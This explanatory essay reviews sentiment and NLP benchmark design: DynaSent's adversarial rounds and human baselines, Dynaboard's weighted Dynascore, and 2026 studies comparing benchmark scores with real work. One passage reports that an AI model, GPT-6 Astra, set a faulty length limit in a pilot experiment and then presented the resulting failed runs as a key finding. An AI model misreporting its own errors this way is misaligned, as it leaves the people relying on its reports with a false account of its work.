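To decide when a round is solved, Potts and colleagues needed a human score to compare with the models' scores. They randomly assigned the five responses to each sentence to five imaginary annotators, one to each, then scored each annotator against the majority label and averaged the scores. The resulting human F1 on the test sets was 88.0 for Round 1 and 90.0 for Round 2.

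Potts and colleagues call these estimates conservative because one careless response lowers the average even when the other four people agree. If every sentence had exactly one dissenter, the imaginary annotators would be wrong 20% of the time, so a score of 88 means that roughly three in five sentences had one. In Round 1, 614 of the 1,280 workers never disagreed with the majority, and neither did 116 of the 244 in Round 2, which Potts and colleagues take as a sign that people can score almost perfectly.

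The perfect records are weaker evidence than they look, because some workers labelled very few sentences. In Round 2, the most common number per worker was one. The estimate of human performance is also biased upward, because the test sets leave out sentences that divided the workers and each response helped decide the label it was scored against. So 88.0 is probably low for a careful reader, but not necessarily for a random person new to the task.

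### What Model 1 gained and lost

Potts and colleagues tested both models on their own two rounds and on three older test sets. The table gives macro-average F1.

| Test set | Model 0 | Model 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment Treebank | 72.2 | 72.7 |
| Yelp | 79.7 | 73.1 |
| Amazon | 76.6 | 72.5 |
| DynaSent Round 1 | 33.3 | 81.4 |
| DynaSent Round 2 | 56.8 | 33.3 |

Model 1 gained 48.1 points on Round 1, but lost 6.6 on Yelp and 4.1 on Amazon. Potts and colleagues had expected some loss, because DynaSent defines neutral differently from the older datasets. But most of the loss was in the positive and negative classes. On Yelp, F1 fell from 90.5 to 83.1 for positive reviews and from 89.1 to 79.6 for negative ones, but only from 59.4 to 56.6 for neutral ones. On Amazon, the neutral score rose.

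Another likely cause is that Model 1 was trained on far fewer of these reviews, with 90,000 from Yelp instead of 650,000 and 400,000 from Amazon instead of 3 million. Potts and colleagues also left out the two-star and four-star reviews to avoid ambiguous cases, although the test sets still included them. Since they changed all of this at once, the comparison can't show how much of the loss came from adding the Round 1 data.

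Surprisingly, the last row of the table shows Model 0 beating its successor, Model 1, by 23.5 points on the Round 2 test set. Potts and colleagues chose sentences for that set that were hard for Model 1, and Model 0 makes partly different mistakes, so the result doesn't mean Model 0 is the better model. The same effect inflates Model 1's 48.1-point gain on Round 1, where Model 0 was the target. Any other reasonable model would have gained some of those points.

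### Whether such a test is fair

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied this problem more broadly. Most of their evidence comes from filtering existing test sets with AFLite, which trains many simple classifiers on the internal representations of one model, the adversary. AFLite removes the examples that most of the classifiers get right, then repeats the process on the rest. They applied it to four datasets, using each of 18 models in turn as the adversary.

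Stronger adversaries generally produced harder tests for all the models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI test, but none exceeded 45% after the strongest adversary filtered it. The ranking of the models also changed from one adversary to the next. A model usually dropped several places when it was its own adversary, and it never rose. A smaller check on two datasets that people wrote to fool live models, including Adversarial NLI, suggested the same pattern, but it involved too few target models for a firm conclusion.

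Phang and colleagues did not test DynaSent, but its scores fit the pattern. They advise researchers not to measure a test's difficulty with the model that helped create it. By that rule, Model 1's score of 33.3 should not count as evidence of how hard Round 2 is. Model 0's score of 56.8 is a better guide, and it is still well below the 79.7 that Model 0 scored on Yelp. So Round 2 was hard even for a model it didn't target, but much less hard than Model 1's score suggests.

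DynaSent avoids one of the faults that Phang and colleagues found. The filter they used tended to keep examples on which human annotators disagreed, so comparisons between models depended on the most disputed labels. DynaSent keeps most such examples out of its test sets by requiring four of five workers to agree on the label.

### Editing a sentence or writing a new one

Potts and colleagues worried that people who have to invent sentences soon fall into habits that become artifacts in the data, so they ran small pilots with and without the prompt sentence.

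When they had no prompt to work from, many workers found they could fool the model by reporting someone else's praise and then contradicting it, for instance by writing that other people had promised something great and were wrong. Dozens of sentences used this trick. Other workers found their own tricks and repeated them.

Almost all workers who were given a prompt edited it, some changing a few words and others rewriting most of the sentence. Their sentences were longer and had a more varied vocabulary than those written from scratch. Potts and colleagues measured variety by repeatedly drawing 100 sentences from each group, taking five words from each sentence and counting the distinct words. On both length and variety, the edited sentences were closer to the real reviews in Round 1.

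As a result, Potts and colleagues dropped the version without prompts and kept its sentences out of the development and test sets. The comparison supports the claim that prompts make the text more natural and varied, but it doesn't show that models learn more from edited sentences, because the researchers did not train separate models on the two kinds. The prompts also introduce a bias, since people who write Yelp reviews are not typical of the population.

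### What counts as neutral

On the older test sets, both models did much worse on neutral texts than on positive or negative ones. Model 0's F1 for neutral was 43.5 on the Treebank and 53.7 on Amazon, compared with at least 84 for positive and negative. Potts and colleagues suspected the labels were at fault. A three-star review may express no opinion, but it may also balance praise against complaint, or come from a customer who couldn't decide.

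They tested this by relabelling the Treebank's development sentences with their own process, using five workers per sentence. The table's rows show the original labels and its columns show the new ones.

| Original label | Now positive | Now negative | Now neutral | Now mixed | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 367 | 5 | 23 | 34 | 15 |
| Negative | 2 | 359 | 8 | 35 | 24 |
| Neutral | 64 | 57 | 44 | 39 | 25 |

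More than 80% of the positive and negative sentences kept their labels, but only 44 of the 229 neutral ones did. Potts and colleagues emphasize the 64 neutral sentences that turned out to be mixed or had no majority label, but another 121 were plainly positive or negative. For instance, all five workers judged "Barely gets off the ground" negative.

Part of the difference may come from how the workers were asked to rate sentiment. The Treebank used a five-point scale, on which a mild opinion can fall in the middle, while DynaSent's workers had no way to mark an opinion as mild. Potts and colleagues think the comparison favours their labels. At the least, it shows that a model trained on one dataset's neutral examples will do badly on the other's.

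Potts and colleagues found further support for this when they gave Model 0 extra training on growing samples of Round 1. Its scores on Round 1 rose for all three labels, but its neutral scores on the three older datasets dropped sharply, so they trained Model 1 from the original RoBERTa instead of continuing from Model 0. On Round 1, Model 1 did slightly better on neutral sentences (83.5) than on positive (80.4) or negative ones (80.2), so a model can learn the neutral category when its labels are consistent.

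### Scores since 2021

The best model that Potts and colleagues had in 2021 used ELECTRA, another transformer. It scored 83.1 on Round 1 and 70.8 on Round 2, about 5 and 19 points below the human estimates.

Beno (2025), in *ELECTRA and GPT-4o*, reports newer results on the same test sets. Beno gave some models extra training on about 102,000 sentences from DynaSent and the Treebank, and asked the others to classify each sentence without this training.

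| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA Large, with extra training | 86.22 | 77.33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.16 | 77.02 |
| GPT-4o | 80.95 | 80.14 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with extra training | 89.65 | 87.00 |
| Human estimate | 88.0 | 90.0 |

The extra training for GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, cost about $33. It raised the model's score above the human estimate on Round 1 and to within three points of it on Round 2. These models date from 2024, and the leading models of late 2026 would probably do better.

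GPT-4o scored almost the same on both rounds, while ELECTRA Large scored nine points lower on Round 2. This may be another effect of the target model, since ELECTRA is more like RoBERTa than GPT-4o is. But ELECTRA was also trained on about six times as many Round 1 sentences as Round 2 sentences, so the cause is uncertain.

Scores on the Treebank have hardly changed in the same period. Model 0 scored 72.2 on the Treebank's test set in 2020, and in Beno's experiments GPT-4o scored 72.08 and GPT-4o-mini with extra training scored 75.83. Such a small change would be expected if many of the Treebank's neutral labels are close to arbitrary, and it is some of the best support for the relabelling.

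Potts and colleagues said they would start a new round, and eventually a version 2, when models solved the existing rounds. Potts said at Carnegie Mellon in April 2021 that the next rounds were in progress, with more emotional dimensions and text other than product reviews. The download script on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, points to version 1.1. No third round or version 2 appears to have come out, although Round 1 has met the makers' standard for replacement since at least January 2025.

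## Dynaboard and what a test score should tell its users

A third round of DynaSent would have given models harder sentences but still produced a single F1 score. Potts's 2021 keynote dealt with how readers interpret such a score. Under its first rule, "Do exactly what you said you would do", researchers should describe their work accurately, disclose its limits and explain the context to outsiders.

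### One result, several readers

Potts adds an engineer to the journalist, researcher and executive who each read the SQuAD result differently. The engineer concludes that question-answering models might now be worth something, and can test that idea in a trial. The score by itself supports only the researcher's narrow reading, that a model beat the human estimate. The executive wants to automate the company's question answering, and needs to know how the company's questions differ from SQuAD's questions about Wikipedia, but the score doesn't show this.

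Papers that introduce a dataset usually explain why and how the researchers built it and how well models do on it. Potts proposed adding a section on "delimiting responsible use", written for well-intentioned readers from outside the field. He tried the idea on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank by asking whether the dataset would suit healthcare, professional evaluations or literary analysis. Its 11,855 sentences all come from film reviews, so a hospital that used it to sort patients' comments would be relying on judgments about films.

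The original purpose of a dataset matters too. In Stanford's *Podcast episode*, from a series Potts recorded in 2022 and 2023, Sam Bowman recalled that researchers on language inference already had some evaluation data, but their big problem was a lack of training data at the scale they needed. SNLI filled that gap, and the field then also treated scores on it as a measure of inference.

Potts separates the rule from the questions of which uses to approve, how to deal with social biases and how to protect a system from attackers. A surveillance tool that works exactly as its makers describe would therefore satisfy the rule.

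### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

The keynote lists needs that a single figure can't capture. In one case, people die if the system misses a safety signal, but reviewers have time to check what it flags. In another, the system has to work over an aging cell network. In a third, the user can't accept worse service for specific groups. The field seems to answer all of these needs with what Potts calls "F1 and friends".

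In the safety case, suppose there are 100 real signals. System A finds 95 of them and raises 100 false alarms, so its F1 is 0.64. System B finds 80 and raises 20 false alarms, so its F1 is 0.80. A leaderboard ranked by F1 would put B first, though B misses 20 signals and A misses only five. If reviewers are available to discard the false alarms, A is the better choice.

Potts linked this habit to what the field rewards. He cited *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), in which Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined 100 highly cited papers. They found that researchers mostly justified their work by qualities such as performance, generalization and efficiency, and very rarely considered negative consequences.

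### What "human performance" measures

A similar objection applies to a benchmark's estimate of human performance. Potts described it as roughly the "average performance of harried crowdworkers doing a machine task repeatedly". In one of his examples, the worker must decide whether "a photo of a race horse" entails, contradicts or is neutral towards "a photo of an athlete". Another example pairs a chef using a barbecue with a person using a machine. He suggested that people would naturally respond to such pairs with "Let's discuss", but the task allows only a label.

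A model that beats this estimate has therefore beaten people at a task designed for machines, under conditions that don't bring out people's best work. The criticism also applies to DynaSent, whose human estimate came from paid crowdworkers, although Potts and colleagues called that estimate conservative.

### How Dynaboard scores a model

In May 2021, Facebook AI described Dynaboard, a leaderboard meant to take such differences into account, in a paper with Potts among its nine authors. Researchers upload the model itself, and the platform runs every model on the same data and virtual hardware. It can also run an old model on a new round of Dynabench data, which makes scores easier to compare across rounds.

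Each model gets five measurements:

- Performance is accuracy, F1 or whatever suits the task.
- Throughput is the number of examples the model processes per second.
- Memory is the average number of gigabytes it uses.
- Fairness is the share of predictions that stay the same when a program changes gendered words or names, for example from "James" to "Jamal".
- Robustness is the share that stay the same after changes such as typing errors.

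These have different units, so the platform converts them all into points of performance before combining them. It sorts the models by performance and takes each neighbouring pair in turn. For each pair, it divides the difference in, say, memory by the difference in performance. The average of these ratios is the exchange rate, which the paper calls the average marginal rate of substitution (AMRS). If half a gigabyte of saved memory trades for one point of accuracy, each gigabyte saved is worth two points. The score for a model *x* is then:

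Dynascore(*x*) = Σ *w*ₘ × *m*(*x*) / AMRS(*m*)

Here *m* stands for each of the five metrics and *w*ₘ is its weight. The weights add up to 1, and by default performance gets a half and the other four get an eighth each. The formula uses memory saved, so that a higher value is always better.

Facebook AI took the idea from Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, who had argued in 2020 that people reading a leaderboard are like consumers with different preferences. But the default exchange rates come from the models researchers had built, not from asking users how much accuracy they would give up for a faster model. The Dynaboard paper presents the rates as a starting point for users to adjust.

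### A small change in weights

In the keynote, Potts showed the question-answering leaderboard under two sets of metric weights. With the default weights of 8 for performance and 2 for each other metric, DeBERTa led ELECTRA-large by 45.92 to 45.79. When Potts raised fairness to 5 and lowered throughput, memory and robustness to 1, ELECTRA-large led by 46.86 to 46.70.

The last two columns break the change down into each metric's effect on ELECTRA-large's lead, calculated by applying the formula to the published measurements. Rounding causes small discrepancies.

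| Metric | DeBERTa | ELECTRA-large | Effect, default weights | Effect, more weight on fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 76.25 | 76.07 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Throughput | 4.47 | 2.37 | −0.11 | −0.05 |
| Memory used (GB) | 6.97 | 25.30 | −0.15 | −0.07 |
| Fairness | 88.33 | 93.13 | +0.13 | +0.33 |
| Robustness | 90.06 | 91.64 | +0.08 | +0.04 |
| Total | | | −0.13 | +0.16 |

A ranking by F1 alone would put DeBERTa ahead of ELECTRA-large by only 0.18 points. The Dynascore makes the choice clearer by also counting fairness, memory use and speed. ELECTRA-large changes its answers less often when names and genders change, but it needs more than three times the memory and runs at about half the speed. A user who cares most about fairness can give it more weight, and raising only that weight from 2 to 5 would also have put ELECTRA-large ahead.

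The drawback is that "best model" no longer has a fixed meaning. A developer could look for the weights that put its own model first, so a Dynascore means little without its weights. Facebook AI advises people to report the weights, the model's rank and the other models' scores alongside it. Scores aren't comparable between tasks, and they change as new models join the leaderboard because the exchange rates change.

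A single pair of models can change the exchange rates substantially. On average, across the seven neighbouring pairs on the question-answering leaderboard, one point of performance trades for about 4.6 points of fairness. Most of that average comes from DeBERTa and ELECTRA-large, whose ratio is nearly 27 because their performance is so close. Without that pair, the average is about 0.9, which makes a point of fairness worth five times as much. The other rates change too, and DeBERTa's default lead grows from 0.13 to about 1.3. The platform ignores only differences in performance below 0.0001, although Facebook AI concedes that many NLP datasets are too small for even a 0.1-point gain to be significant.

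The fairness and robustness metrics can also reward a program that ignores its input. A program that gives every text the same label scores 100 on both, because changing the text never changes the label. On the sentiment leaderboard, such a program ranked just above FastText, a small and fast classifier, by 57.94 to 57.39, even though its F1 was only 35.93 and FastText's was 53.32. When Facebook AI shifted weight to throughput and memory, FastText rose to third place, above ALBERT, a transformer with an F1 of 70.61. That ranking may suit an engineer with a tiny device, but few other users would want it.

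Dynaboard's developers hesitated to include a fairness metric because it might give people a false sense of security, but they decided that an imperfect metric was better than none. This decision is defensible as long as users know that the metric covers only a few substitutions of names and gendered words. Potts's first rule requires this kind of disclosure.

### From single models to whole systems

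Dynaboard ranks models, but Potts's later work pays more attention to the systems that people build around them. The keynote had already compared three systems on the question of when Stanford University was founded. A language model outputs "1891", a search engine returns a list of pages, and a system that combines both returns quoted passages that put the founding in 1885 and the opening in 1891. Only the combined system met all three of Potts's criteria: users can see where the answer came from, the operator can update the information, and the system brings several sources together.

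In his 2023 Stanford lectures, Potts largely kept to the 2021 case against fixed tests and added newer results. The emphasis had moved by 2024, when Zaharia, Khattab, Potts and eight colleagues wrote in *The shift from models to compound AI systems* that the best results increasingly come from systems with several components. Potts gave a Stanford webinar on the same theme on November 20, 2024. According to Recall's machine-written summary, *Large Language Models Get the Hype, but Compound Systems Are the Future* (2024), he thought headlines about models led people to overlook this trend.

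The change is in what to evaluate, and the earlier criticism still stands. If a product combines a model with a search engine and other tools, the model's benchmark score is only indirect evidence about the product. A leaderboard like Dynaboard would have to accept whole systems and test them in the form people use.

Potts has since spoken more about building systems and understanding models than about benchmarks. No title after 2021 in his *Selected talks* mentions benchmarks. He lists a July 2025 webinar on making generative AI useful, and November 2025 talks on skeptical views of interpretability research and on prompt optimizers, programs that improve a model's instructions.

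### Benchmark scores and real work in 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has run one of the more direct tests of whether scores mislead users. It gave models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026) that the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average.

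They stress that a task scored at 65% still counts as failed, because a manager would reject or revise the work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a length limit for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

The next month, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the newer versions roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results but were 17 points apart on Epoch's own tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, behind Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task.

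This supports Potts's view that a general score is a poor guide to a particular use, but the evidence is limited. The October version had only 11 tasks, all from one organization, so the 17-point difference may be smaller elsewhere. Hong and colleagues had also removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Dropping tasks that models pass makes the remaining set harder, much as adversarial collection does, and makes "none passed" less surprising. Both October leaders were also near the top of the index, so it did identify strong models.

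An overall index can also hide differences between subjects. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's index but trailed by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A company that chose a coding assistant by the overall score would have picked the model that scored lower on software engineering.

Tests based on professional work also disagree. In November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, the reverse of Epoch's order, but judged it bad at software engineering. The benchmark has 206 tasks from 11 fields where Kan, Megalaa and colleagues expect the best models to matter most, including chip design, finance and law. It leaves out fields such as government and real estate. The choice of fields works like Dynaboard's weights,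 but readers can't easily change it.

Better human baselines don't remove the problem either. OpenAI's GDPval compares models with experienced professionals on realistic job tasks, so the complaint about harried crowdworkers doesn't apply. Yet Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* noted that GPT-5.2 matched those experts soon after the benchmark's release, while the economic effects of AI stayed muted. Slow adoption could explain part of the muted effects. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point to the tasks, which are well defined and relatively self-contained. They still expect progress on such benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness.

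The Remote Labor Index is stricter. It uses real freelance projects, and human judges compare each result with the work of a paid professional. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects at the index's release. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, so even a low score on a demanding test can go out of date quickly.

### Tests that mark right answers wrong

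Potts's main concern is that scores overstate ability, but a faulty test can also understate it. SWE-bench Verified gives models real programming problems and runs automatic tests on their solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported that models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises scores, and that many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowers them. A reader therefore can't tell from the score alone whether it overstates or understates a model's ability.

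OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. A newer fixed test can have the same kind of fault as the one it replaces, and small differences in score between leading models may reflect the faults more than skill.

Some recent proposals closely resemble Potts's call for disclosure. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) urge policymakers, a group missing from the keynote's list of readers, to demand evidence for the specific claim a company makes. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results, any hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaked problems and a second score on any cleaner subset. The second score would give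 the engineer and the executive some idea of how much faulty questions had distorted the first.

Few benchmarks seem ready for this. Epoch also reviews other groups' benchmarks. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch's reviewers had approved one new benchmark, found three flawed, and lacked enough information to judge four others.
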